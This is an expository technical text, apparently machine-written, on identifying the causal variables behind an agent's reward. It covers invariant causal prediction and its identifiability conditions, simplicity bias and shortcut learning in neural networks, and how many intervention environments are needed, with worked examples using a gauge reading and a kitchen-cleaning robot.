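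Even when the weights are correct, the zero weight on x3 shows only that x3 is not a parent of the reward. x3 could still be an ancestor that acts through x2. The equations x3 = x2 + δ and x2 = 0.98 · x3 + δ', where δ' is independent noise with variance 0.02, describe the joint distribution of x2 and x3 equally well, so no number of simultaneous measurements of these Gaussian variables can show which one is causal. If the second equation were causal, forcing the gauge to 10 would change the reward, and an agent would have to keep x3.

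### What the order of events settles

An agent that observes events in sequence can find the direction of the arrow between x2 and x3. In Lyle's random-walk version of the example, where x3 follows x2 one step late, the agent can regress the next value of each variable on all the current values. In the regressions for x2 and x3, the current x2 gets a weight of 1 and the current x3 gets a weight of 0, so x2 influences x3 but x3 does not influence x2. Since x3 also gets a weight of 0 in the regression for the reward, it is not an ancestor of the reward.

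The delay also makes x3 easier to separate from x2, especially when x2 changes quickly. At any moment, x3 differs from x2 by the last step of the random walk as well as by the gauge's noise. If the steps have variance 1 and the gauge noise has variance 0.0203, the two variables are soon correlated at more than 0.99, but the weight on x3 in the regression for the reward has a standard error of only about 0.03 after 1,000 steps. If x2 moves slowly, with steps of variance 0.01, the standard error is 0.18, almost as large as in the version without time.

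The order of events also rules out some effects of the target as causes. A display that shows the current reward only after it occurs cannot have caused that reward, and an agent that predicts only from earlier observations cannot use the display to predict it. But order alone does not rule out a counter that shows the total of past rewards, because the counter comes before the next reward. It may also predict that reward well if high rewards tend to follow high rewards.

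Hidden common causes also remain a problem. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the behaviour T comes after the image, so T cannot have caused anything in it. But the vertical bar still predicts T, because a hidden coin toss affects both.

Observing a sequence over time also doesn't make noisy measurement easier to deal with. In the slow random walk, if the agent sees the current x2 with a noise variance of 0.1, the delayed gauge is still the better measure of x2, and an agent that uses only its current observation should put a weight of about 0.77 on the gauge. Finally, if a copy moves at the same moment as its cause and never deviates from it, the sequence of events contains no more information than a single snapshot.

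### Which feature a neural network adopts

When two inputs predict the target equally well, which one a neural network relies on depends on how it learns. Researchers call the tendency toward simple patterns simplicity bias. They call the result shortcut learning when the simple pattern works in training but fails elsewhere.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with two classes and 50 inputs, any one of which was enough to identify the class. One input needed only a single cut-off to separate the classes, while each of the others needed four because the classes alternated across five bands. To find out which inputs a trained network used, they replaced the values of some inputs with values from other examples and scored how well the network still ranked the examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

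Shah and colleagues found that scrambling the one simple input reduced the networks' score to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex inputs left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex inputs and one simple one. Yet the networks could learn the complex inputs, because they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple one.

They found the same pattern in images. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or a truck at the bottom, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks classified the images perfectly from the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicle.

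Networks can rely on a simple input even when it is a worse predictor than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple input allowed 95% accuracy and every complex one allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple input and reached about 95%, even after a search over training settings. Neither averaging the predictions of several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

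Shah and colleagues also proved that, on a simplified dataset, a network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the simple input. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that such demonstrations depend on partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general definition. They define the term rigorously and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

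The number of cut-offs is only one way to measure how easy an input is to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the class, from availability, how easily a model can extract it. They generated two hidden numbers, each with the same sign as the class in 90% of cases, spread them over 100 inputs, and amplified one of them. The networks relied more on the amplified number, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive than the other. In images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, a standard network relied more on whichever shape was larger.

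Hermann and colleagues measure this bias by comparing each network with the best possible classifier, because that classifier may itself use both features, as the regression with the noisy cause does. Linear models showed little bias relative to the best classifier, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. The linear result agrees with the regression examples, where the units of measurement matter for an exact copy but eventually stop mattering for a near copy. The two numbers in this experiment were correlated but not identical, so a linear model had a unique best solution.

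However, a linear model can still learn the wrong feature first. In a toy model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a core input always agrees with the class and has strength βc. A spurious input has strength βs and agrees with the class with probability α. The spurious input dominates if

βs · (2α − 1) > βc.

The two sides are proportional to the first changes that gradient descent makes to the two weights when it starts from zero. If the spurious input is right 95% of the time, it has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core input for its weight to grow faster at first. If training continues long enough, the 5% of exceptions force a linear classifier to rely on the core input, but without exceptions, training doesn't correct the classifier's reliance on the spurious input.

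*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training a wide network on one example changes its predictions on others. The network learns features fastest when they align with the kernel's strongest components, and the experiments test whether those features also have more influence after training.

### How the choice changes with more data

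Later work suggests that simplicity bias is less absolute than it appeared in 2020. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple ones predict the class only for some subgroups. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the simple feature predicted the class for every example.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network switches from one feature to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. The cost of the model is paid once, while the cost of the corrections grows with every example. A more complicated but more accurate model therefore becomes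 worthwhile when the number of training examples exceeds

(extra bits to describe the model) / (bits saved per example).

The formula gives a different answer for each of the three situations. Suppose the inputs are images, and a model that reads the cause, x2, from them takes 500 bits more to describe than one that reads the gauge. If the gauge is a near copy of x2, reading x2 saves about 0.014 bits per example, so a learner of this kind would switch from the gauge to x2 at about 35,000 examples. If the gauge is an exact copy, the saving is zero and the learner never switches. If the cause is measured with noise and the gauge instead takes 500 more bits to read, the learner starts with the measured cause and adds the gauge after about 10,000 examples, so a smaller dataset would have been safer.

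Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below or above 5, but the digit's colour and a small watermark at the edge of the image could also predict it. When the colour was an easy but less reliable cue, networks relied on it at first and switched to the digit's shape as the dataset grew. When the watermark was reliable but hard to learn, networks used the shape at first and then switched to the watermark. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the theory assumes that each candidate model uses a separate feature, whereas real networks blend features and switch gradually.

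*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares a simple feedforward network with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each feature was a parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain unknown positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Longer strings make a parity harder to learn. In one experiment, an 8-bit parity agreed with the label 85% of the time, while a second parity varied in length and reliability. With 80,000 or more examples, both networks learned to use the better feature in every case.

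Results were worse in a harder experiment, where five short parities each agreed with the label 60% of the time and one longer parity always agreed with it. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9% training accuracy but generally had trouble using the longer parity once it had 10 bits or more. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the feedforward network improved, but the transformer often did worse than before.

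Larger datasets also need more training. On a single 18-bit parity, the transformer reached 76% test accuracy with 8,000 examples and a fixed number of training steps. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it stayed at chance. It reached 100% when Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data. Paren cautions that the two networks also differed in size, settings and input format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture. Still, a network that depends on a shortcut after training on a large dataset may not have trained for long enough.

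Simplicity bias, a preference for simple features, helps whenever the real cause is the simpler feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. After further training on specific tasks, the models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images from a changed distribution, while more complex models were better at resisting inputs designed to mislead them.

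*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes changing the mix of training examples for language models. A small model, trained briefly, identifies the examples that have no easy feature, and these then appear more often in the full model's training data. This lowered the validation loss, but the method can help with a shortcut only if the training data contain examples on which the shortcut fails.

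In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) measured how many such examples a network needs. They generated points from two binary variables, A and B, where A normally influences B. The network had to predict A and could be misled by features of B. In a small share of the samples, they set B independently of A, which broke the correlation.

When the boundary for A was easy to learn, ordinary training lost accuracy only if the correlation was intact in about 99% of the samples. Even then, 1% broken samples was enough to prevent any loss if the intact and broken samples came in separate training batches. Networks needed more broken samples when the boundary was more complicated, and larger networks performed better. But when noise made it impossible to predict A perfectly from its own features, larger networks were more likely to rely on B, especially if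 broken samples were scarce. In all these tests, the broken samples came from deliberate interventions on B, so an analyst with only passive data from one kitchen would not have them.

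## Choosing interventions that identify the causal variables

In the three-variable example, forcing the gauge to a new reading would show that x3 does not affect the reward. But an analyst who has not seen the equations does not know which variable to force, or whether one intervention is enough. Peters and colleagues answer these questions for linear models.

Invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables that belong to every set of inputs that passes the invariance test. The set of the target's parents always passes if no environment intervenes on the target itself, so with unlimited data the result contains only parents. A new environment can make more sets fail but can't make a failed set pass, so it can only add variables to the result. The remaining question is which environments are enough for the result to include every parent.

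### The identifiability theorem

The theorem concerns a target Y and other variables, all observed. In the first environment, which is purely observational, every variable follows a linear equation with independent Gaussian noise, and the causal graph has no cycles. The other environments also follow linear equations, and the equation for Y, including its noise, is the same in every environment. The variables common to all invariant sets are then exactly the parents of Y if one of these three conditions holds.

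- **Do-interventions.** For each variable X_j other than Y, some environment intervenes on X_j alone and sets it to a value different from its observational mean.
- **Noise interventions.** For each variable X_j other than Y, some environment intervenes on the noise of X_j alone. If it multiplies the noise by a factor c_j, which may be random, the mean of c_j² must be finite and different from 1. If it adds a shift, the shift must have a nonzero mean or a finite, positive variance.
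- **Simultaneous noise interventions.** There are only two environments, and the second changes the noise of every variable other than Y at once. The factors c_j are random, non-negative and independent of each other and of everything else. Each has a probability density and a finite mean square. The coefficients in the equations for variables other than Y may change as well.

These conditions are sufficient, but Peters and colleagues note that they are not necessary in general.

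### The eight subsets of the three-variable example

In the three-variable example, the target is the reward R = x1 + x2 + ε, and x3 = x2 + δ is the gauge reading. The analyst finds the best weights for each set of inputs in the observational environment, then uses them in an environment with one do-intervention. The table shows the average error after the intervention, where error is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. In the observational environment, every average error is zero.

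| Inputs in the set | Weights | do(x1 = 2) | do(x2 = 2) | do(x3 = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.04 | −1.96 |
| x1, x2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | 1, 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 | −1.96 |
| x2, x3 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, whenever the average error is zero, the rest of the error's distribution is also unchanged. A set is therefore invariant if it has a zero in the column for every intervention the analyst performed.

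Suppose the analyst intervenes only on x3, the gauge. Six sets pass, including the empty set, because the intervention doesn't change the reward's distribution. The experiment shows that x3 can't replace x2, but the intersection of the six sets is empty, so the method identifies no causes.

Intervening only on x1 leaves four sets that pass, and x1 is the only variable in all four. Intervening only on x2 likewise identifies only x2. With both interventions, only {x1, x2} and {x1, x2, x3} pass, and their intersection is the correct answer, {x1, x2}. The full set passes because its formula gives x3 a weight of zero, but x3 is not in the intersection because {x1, x2} also passes.

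Two interventions are enough here, although the theorem requires three. Adding do(x3 = 2) does not change which sets survive, but it makes {x1, x3} much easier to reject from finite data. Under do(x3 = 2), the average error for that set is −1.96, which a handful of samples would reveal. Without this intervention, the analyst has to rely on do(x2 = 2), where the average error is only 0.04 and its standard error with 1,000 samples is about 0.03. Refitting the weights under do(x2 = 2) gives clearer evidence, since the best weight on the gauge drops from 0.98 to 0.

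If x3 were an exact copy of x2, the third intervention would be essential. Both entries of 0.04 would become zero, so {x1, x3} would pass as well as {x1, x2}. Without the third intervention, the analyst could identify only x1, even after intervening on both causes.

### Why single interventions are enough

The proof for single interventions shows that a set S can't pass if it leaves out a parent. The errors of its formula can be written as

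error = Σ_k α_k X_k + ε_Y,

where α_k is the true coefficient of X_k in the equation for Y minus the weight that the formula gives it. A parent outside S has a weight of zero, so its α_k is not zero.

Among the variables with nonzero α_k, choose a youngest one, meaning that no path of arrows leads from it to another such variable. Intervening on this variable alone changes only its own term in the sum, so no other term can offset the change. Setting the variable to a changes the average error by α_k · (a − its old mean). Multiplying its noise by c changes the variance of the error by α_k² · Var(ε_k) · (mean of c² − 1). The conditions of the theorem make these changes nonzero, so S is not invariant. Every invariant set therefore contains all the parents. Since the set of parents is itself invariant, the intersection of all invariant sets is exactly the set of parents.

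For the set {x1, x3}, the differences α are 0 for x1, 1 for x2 and −0.98 for x3. The youngest variable with a nonzero difference is x3, because x2 causes it. Setting x3 to 2 moves the average error by −0.98 × 2 = −1.96. Setting x2 to 2 also moves x3 by 2, so the two effects almost cancel and the average error moves by only 2 − 1.96 = 0.04. This is why the theorem requires interventions on variables that turn out not to be causes. A wrong formula may use such a variable as a substitute for a cause, and intervening on the cause then also changes the substitute, which may leave the average error almost unchanged.

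Noise interventions behave the same way. If the analyst doubles the noise of x2, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4, the error variance of the formula for {x1, x3} changes by only about 0.001. Raising the variance of δ to 1 almost doubles the error variance, from 1.02 to 1.96.

Requiring a do-intervention to avoid the old mean also rules out a cancellation. In a counterexample from Peters and colleagues, with the variables renamed, the equations are R = u + v + ε and v = −u + η, where u and η have the same distribution with mean zero. In the observational environment, u cancels and R = η + ε. Under do(u = 0), R is again η + ε, and under do(v = 0) it is u + ε. The reward has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes and the method finds nothing. Setting u and v to 1 instead of 0 identifies both. Intervening at the mean doesn't always prevent identification.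 In the three-variable example, do(x1 = 0) still reduces the variance of the reward from 3 to 2, so the empty set fails.

### Why simultaneous interventions work only for almost all scalings

When the noise of several variables changes at once, the changes can offset each other. Suppose the second environment multiplies the noise of x1 and x2 by fixed factors c1 and c2, respectively. The reward's variance becomes c1² + c2² + 1. If c1² = 0.5 and c2² = 1.5, the variance is 3, as before, and the reward is still Gaussian with mean zero. The empty set passes, so the analyst identifies nothing even though both causes have changed.

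Such coincidences require c1² + c2² = 2. The pairs of factors that satisfy this equation form an arc, which has no area, so a pair drawn at random from a probability density has zero chance of satisfying it. Each of the other sets that lack a parent can also pass only if the factors satisfy one particular equation. Fixed factors therefore identify the parents for almost all choices, but factors close to satisfying one of these equations would need a great deal of data.

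In the theorem, the factors vary from sample to sample within the second environment. The errors of any formula are Gaussian in the observational environment, so a set can pass only if its errors are also Gaussian in the second one. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if a sum of independent variables is Gaussian, each variable is Gaussian too, so the disturbed noise c_k · ε_k would have to be Gaussian. Comparing its second and fourth moments shows that this requires c_k² to be constant, which is impossible if c_k has a probability density.

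For example, if c_k varies uniformly between 0 and 2, the disturbed noise has a kurtosis (fourth moment divided by squared variance) of 5.4, whereas every Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3.

This argument doesn't apply to a test that compares only the weights and the variance of the errors. Peters and colleagues state that all three parts of the theorem also hold for this weaker test, but one of their counterexamples contradicts this for simultaneous interventions. In it, X is the only cause of Y, with Y = X + ε_Y, and the second environment multiplies X by a random factor whose mean square is 1. The variance of Y stays the same, so the empty set passes the weaker test. An analyst who uses this test must also assume that the changes in variance don't cancel.

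### When fewer interventions are enough

Peters and colleagues expect that intervening on some of the target's ancestors will often suffice, and they prove this for one case. In that case, the target has a youngest parent, meaning one with no path of arrows to any other parent, and every other parent has an arrow to it. A single do-intervention or noise intervention on this parent then identifies all the parents, under the same conditions on the intervention's size as before. The analyst doesn't need to know which parent is the youngest. The result holds with probability one if the nonzero coefficients and noise variances are drawn from a density, because exact cancellations then have probability zero.

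The three-variable example does not meet this condition, because x1 and x2 are independent. Suppose instead that x2 = x1 plus standard normal noise. In the observational environment, the best formula using only x2 gives it a weight of 1.5, because x2 also carries information about x1. Under do(x2 = 2), this formula predicts an average reward of 3, but the actual average is 2. So {x2} fails, as does every other set except {x1, x2} and {x1, x2, x3}. This one intervention identifies both causes, because leaving out x1 distorts the weight on x2.

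Other interventions are less informative. Intervening on an effect of the target only rules that variable out as a parent, and intervening on a variable unrelated to everything else achieves nothing. The best next experiment also depends on earlier results. After do(x1 = 2) in the original example, the analyst knows that x1 is a cause but not whether x2 or x3 is. Intervening on x2 would complete the answer, while intervening on x3 would leave x1 as the only identified cause. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) develops ways to choose successive experiments for this method. These use the sets that have passed so far, which include the true parents with high probability.

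Interventions further up the causal chain can leave the intersection empty even when they affect the target. Suppose two kitchens differ only in what people had for dinner, which affects the reward for scrubbing only through the dirt on the plates. The reward then has the same distribution in both kitchens given either the dirt or the dinner. Both {dirt} and {dinner} pass the invariance test, so the intersection is empty.

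*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) proposes a different rule for such cases, which is to take the union of the minimally invariant sets. These are the invariant sets that contain no smaller invariant set. In the kitchen example, the union contains both the dinner and the dirt. The paper proves that the union contains only ancestors of the target, is itself invariant and includes every variable in the intersection. This suits an agent that needs ancestors as well as parents. But the rule still returns nothing when the only intervention is on x3, because the empty set is then the only minimally invariant set.

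### From the reward's parents to all its ancestors

The theorem identifies the parents of one target, but an agent needs all the ancestors of the reward. Proposition 8.4.3 in Lyle's thesis extends the result to all the ancestors by applying the theorem repeatedly. If the structural causal model and the training environments satisfy the theorem's conditions, the set of ancestors is identifiable. The map that keeps only those variables is then a model-irrelevance abstraction for every test environment that intervenes on non-ancestors. The earlier version by Zhang and colleagues states more explicitly that rewards and transitions must be linear and that the conditions must hold with respect to each ancestor of the reward.

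Suppose the robot's reward depends on the dirt on a plate. The next amount of dirt depends on the current dirt and the remaining soap, and the next amount of soap depends only on the current amount. When the target is the reward, the method returns the dirt. When the target is the next amount of dirt, it returns the dirt and the soap. When the target is the next amount of soap, it returns only the soap, so there are no new variables and the search ends. Each run moves one arrow back from the reward, so the search eventually reaches every ancestor. It includes only ancestors, because a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor.

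The choice of environments depends on the target. When the target is the next value of the dirt, the analyst must leave out any environment that interferes with how the dirt evolves, because even the true parents would fail the test there. Peters and colleagues did this when they searched for yeast genes that influence other genes. To find the causes of one gene's activity, they excluded data from strains in which experimenters had deleted that gene.

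This is a problem for variables that depend on their own past. The current dirt is a candidate parent of the next dirt, so the theorem requires an intervention on it. Holding the dirt fixed at every step would also fix the next dirt, which is the target. Setting the dirt only at the start of an episode avoids this, because the first transition then follows the usual equation. If no such environment is available, the theorem gives no guarantee for that run. Missing the dirt itself would do little harm, because the robot has already selected it, but the run could also miss the soap.

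Simultaneous noise interventions are harder to reuse. Lyle says that the proposition needs either an intervention on each variable or a simultaneous one. A single environment that disturbs all the variables at once works when the reward is the target, but in the next run it also disturbs the new target. The analyst would need another environment for each new target, one that leaves that target's noise unchanged. Lyle's random-walk version of the three-variable example does not show this problem because x1 and x2 depend only on their own past values, so the first run already finds every ancestor.

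When nobody knows which environments disturbed the target, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that at most V of them did. A set then passes if it is invariant across some group of environments that leaves out at most V of them. This makes it easier for wrong sets to pass, so the intersection may be smaller. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023), in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, instead use interventions on the target in linear models. They consider the original conditions restrictive in the causal graphs and experiments they allow, and prove that the parents are identifiable under milder assumptions.

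The theorem also assumes that no variables are hidden. With hidden common causes, the intersection may contain variables that are not parents of the target. Peters and colleagues prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, it still contains only ancestors, provided that no dependences cancel exactly. An agent looking for ancestors can tolerate this error, but it may not find all of them, and a run that returns too few variables may end the search early.

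### A variable that never changes in training

The second half of Lyle's proposition is a partial converse. If the training environments don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, there may be a map that is a model-irrelevance abstraction in training but not in every environment in the family. The proof uses a non-ancestor that has the same constant value in every training environment. A map that keeps this variable along with the ancestors satisfies both conditions of the definition, because keeping a constant doesn't split any group of observations.

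For example, suppose the kitchen light was on throughout training, and scrubbing cleans a dirty plate with probability 0.8. Under a map that keeps the plate and the light, the probability of moving to "clean plate, light on" is 0.8. In the test environment, a faulty switch turns the light on or off with equal probability at each step, so the same probability from the same starting observation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Because the probability differs between the two environments, the map is not an abstraction for the whole family. Zhang and colleagues give the same argument with Gaussian noise instead of a coin flip.

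The converse needs the word "may" because the three-variable example shows that the method can succeed even when the theorem's conditions are not met. The constant variable does not make the intersection rule give a wrong answer either. If the plate and the light together form an invariant set, so does the plate alone, and the intersection drops the light.

A constant cause is more dangerous for this rule. If every training kitchen had the same amount of soap, sets without soap would pass, and the intersection would leave soap out. Only an environment where the amount of soap varies can prevent this mistake.

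### The conflict with the block MDP family

Both of the theorem's conditions on single interventions require interventions on the causes as well as on the spurious variables, but lasting interventions on the causes would break the dynamics that environments in a block MDP family share. Taken literally, Lyle's proposition therefore describes a family that can't exist, because its training environments would need both these interventions and shared dynamics.

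If the analyst respects this restriction, the only permitted intervention is on x3, and the intersection is empty, as the last column of the table shows. The same is true of any such family, because the reward depends only on its ancestors and on noise, and no environment disturbs either. As long as the agent starts in the same hidden states and acts on them in the same way, the reward has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set passes.

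The agent's starting states and actions can still vary somewhat, because the members of the family share their dynamics but not necessarily the states the agent visits. The robot could start some episodes with unusually dirty plates, or scrub at random in one kitchen and systematically in another. Either choice would change how often each amount of dirt occurs without changing what scrubbing does to it. Each episode yields only one transition from a chosen starting state, but an agent that can restart easily could collect many such transitions.

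### Using some environments only to find the variables

Lyle has two replies to the conflict. One is to use the training environments that intervene on causes to find the causal variables, but not to learn the value function, which predicts returns. An engineer might lock one joint of a simulated robot, then another, and run the selection method on the resulting data. The agent would then learn its value function in environments where all the joints move normally and only spurious variables differ, so it would not learn from the locked robot's misleading returns.

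This reply is sound when someone can carry out the interventions, as in a simulator. It is less useful when the environments are existing hospitals or kitchens that differ only in superficial ways, because the data then contain no interventions on causes. The analyst also can't reduce the number of interventions by targeting only the causes, since nobody knows in advance which variables are causes. The data from the locked robot are still useful in the second stage, though. They show how the other joints move, because an intervention on one variable leaves the equations of the others unchanged.

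### Taking the largest invariant set

Lyle's other reply involves no interventions on the causes of the reward. The training environments include a do-intervention on every variable that is not an ancestor of the reward, and the method returns the largest invariant set instead of the intersection of the invariant sets. Lyle states that this preserves identifiability but does not prove it.

In the three-variable example, the only non-ancestor is x3, so the relevant column is again do(x3 = 2). The largest set that passes is {x1, x2, x3}, which contains the spurious variable, so the reply fails if "invariant" refers to predicting the reward. The reply would succeed if x3 were a display showing the reward with a little noise. The formula would then put most of its weight on the display, and every set containing x3 would fail once the analyst forced the display to a new value.

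One remedy is to select only the variables with nonzero weights. The formula for the full set has weights 1, 1 and 0, which correctly gives {x1, x2}. However, ordinary regression finds the same weights in a single environment if the inputs include every cause and no effects of the reward. The intervention makes the estimates more precise. If half of 1,000 samples come from do(x3 = 2), the standard error of the weight on x3 falls from 0.22 to 0.03. The intervention also distinguishes x3 from another input when x3 is an exact copy of it.

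Another remedy is to require that an invariant set predict its own next values as well as the reward, with the same formula in every environment, as in the transition condition for an abstraction. Suppose the non-ancestors in the kitchen are the steam on the window and a wall clock. One environment keeps the window dry, and another stops the clock. Any set that includes the steam or the clock fails, because neither follows the same formula in every environment. The ancestors still pass, so they form the largest set that passes. This fixes Lyle's second reply, provided that the environments share enough values for the comparison.

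The repaired rule is hard to apply when the analyst designs the interventions, because it requires an intervention on every non-ancestor and on no ancestor, and the analyst would already have to know which variables are ancestors. If an intervention affected the dirt on the plates, the rule would discard the dirt along with the steam. The rule makes more sense when the analyst does not design the environments and has good reason to believe that they differ only superficially, as with several cameras filming the same robot.

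When interventions are missing, the intersection and the largest set also make opposite errors. The intersection may leave out a cause that never varied, while the largest set keeps any spurious variable that no intervention disturbed. Patel derives two selection rules that fail in different ways and finds that the more conservative one controls false positives. An agent can often notice an omitted cause more easily than a retained spurious variable. Omitting a cause already worsens predictions during training if the cause varies there, but a spurious variable may do no visible harm until its behaviour changes in a new environment.

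## Deciding how many environments to collect and how different to make them

The identifiability theorem of Peters and colleagues assumes unlimited data, so a do-intervention that moves a variable by a thousandth of a unit is as useful as one that moves it by ten units. With a finite sample, the smaller intervention would be useless. An analyst with a limited budget therefore has to decide how many environments to collect and how much they should differ.

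### The cost of exposing a near copy

In the three-variable example, the hardest wrong set to reject is {x1, x3}, which replaces x2 with the gauge reading. Its error variance is 1.0199 in the observational environment. The theorem covers an intervention that doubles the variance of x2, but in that second environment the error variance rises only to 1.0203, or to 1.0201 if the analyst refits the weights, because the gauge reading changes with x2.

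To compare interventions, suppose the analyst already knows the observational environment well, tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of rejecting the wrong set. The number of samples needed from the new environment is then about

n = 7.85 · V / c²,

where c is the change in an average error or a weight, and V/n is the sampling variance of its estimate. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Setting x2 to 5, for example, shifts the average error by c = 0.0995 with V = 1.02, which gives about 800 samples.

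| Second environment | Change for the set {x1, x3} | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| variance of x2 doubled | best weight on x3 goes from 0.980 to 0.990 | 41,000 |
| variance of δ doubled | best weight on x3 goes from 0.980 to 0.961 | 21,000 |
| x2 set to 5 | average error goes from 0 to 0.10 | 800 |
| variance of δ raised to 1 | best weight on x3 goes from 0.98 to 0.50 | 26 |
| x3 drawn at random from its usual distribution | best weight on x3 goes from 0.98 to 0 | 16 |
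| x3 set to 5 | average error goes from 0 to −4.90 | 1 |

An analyst who checked only the error variance in the first row would need about 100 million samples. With x2 set to 5, refitting the weights reduces that to about 400. Moving x2 further does not lower the 400, because the gauge then varies only through its own small noise δ.

The most efficient way to separate a near copy from its cause is therefore to move the copy by an amount comparable to the cause's spread. Doubling the variance of δ changes the right variable, but by far too little, because it raises the standard deviation of δ only from 0.14 to 0.20.

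The analyst still needs interventions on the causes, because an intervention on x3 alone leaves the empty set invariant. With three environments that set x1, x2 and x3 to 5 in turn, every wrong set has an average error of at least 4.9 in one of them, and a few samples from each are enough. Without the third environment, the analyst needs hundreds.

### Differences that are too small or too large

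Patel's general requirement is that every wrong set departs from invariance by at least a fixed margin, and that the estimation error is small enough to detect this departure. In the best case, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the margin. The margin measures squared differences between conditional distributions, so halving the differences quadruples the number of samples needed, as in the formula above. When the relationships are harder to estimate, that number grows faster as the margin shrinks.

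In Patel's simulations, larger samples made the true causes easier to recover, even though the causes were equally identifiable at every sample size. The simulations had 1,000 candidate variables, four true causes and five environments, and a first screening step cut the candidates to ten. The invariance test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 possible sets of four variables with 500 samples, and four with 2,000. The smallest accepted set matched the true causes exactly in none of the eight runs with 250 samples and in three of the eight with 2,000.

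The number of sets also matters, because one wrong acceptance can spoil the answer. In a smaller study with eight variables and 500 samples, each kind of decision was correct at least 92% of the time, but all the decisions needed for the right answer were correct in only 38% of runs.

Very large differences between environments can also make an invariance test unreliable, because the test has to compare the target at similar input values and strong interventions can leave the environments with few values in common. Patel measured how often various tests rejected the true parents when the error rate should have been 5%. In the linear case, two natural designs rejected them 49% and 100% of the time. The second design has to estimate which environment a sample came from, and strong interventions make that almost certain from the inputs alone. The design Patel adopted had error rates between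 6% and 9%.

In the three-variable example, a gauge reading of 5 is about five standard deviations from the mean, so the single sample in the table is enough only if the formula stays linear that far out. Drawing x3 at random from its usual distribution avoids this assumption for the set {x1, x3}, because its inputs then have the same distribution in both environments. This takes 16 samples instead of one, which is worthwhile for an analyst who doubts the linear model.

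An extra environment adds little beyond its samples if it has the same spurious relationships as an existing one. In a simulation, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) added five environments one at a time, the second with the same spurious relationships as the first. The method recovered the correct set of features more often after the third environment was added. Adding the second may have improved recovery, but the paper attributes this partly to the method's built-in preference for invariance, which strengthens with the number of environments. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a smaller example with two features and 200 samples per environment. With two environments, two sets of features were both invariant, and the method split the probability between them. With a third environment, only one set was still invariant.

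### Counting environments when features are learned

Two environments can be enough when the analyst chooses among observed variables, as they are for the simultaneous noise interventions of Peters and colleagues. A network that learns its own features from images may need many more, because it can combine spurious inputs into new spurious features.

Suppose a robot has to tell dirty plates from clean ones, and steam on the window and puddles on the floor both go with dirty plates. Measured from a midpoint, steam in the first kitchen averages ±2 (plus for dirty plates, minus for clean ones) and puddles average ±1. In the second kitchen, steam averages ±1 and puddles ±2. Each has independent noise of variance 1. The best weight on steam differs between the kitchens, and so does the best weight on puddles, whether the robot uses one or both. But the sum of steam and puddles averages ±3 in both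 kitchens, with the same variance, so it looks as stable as a real cause. A third kitchen with steam at ±1 and puddles at 0 would show that the sum isn't stable, because its average there is only ±1.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) generalise this argument in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They study the training objective from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which is designed to find features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. In their model, the causal features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The d_e spurious features are Gaussian, with means and a variance that depend on the environment. The observed input is a linear mixture of all the features, and each environment provides unlimited samples.

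Apart from degenerate cases, the best solution of the objective is the correct one if and only if the number of environments E is greater than d_e. The reason is that a combination of spurious features, with weights p, has the same best classifier everywhere if

p · μ_e = c · σ_e² for every environment e,

where μ_e is the vector of spurious means, σ_e² is their variance and c is a constant. This is one linear equation per environment, with d_e unknown weights. If there are no more equations than unknowns and the mean vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists. The resulting classifier also has a lower training error than the correct one, because it uses more information, so better optimisation does not help.

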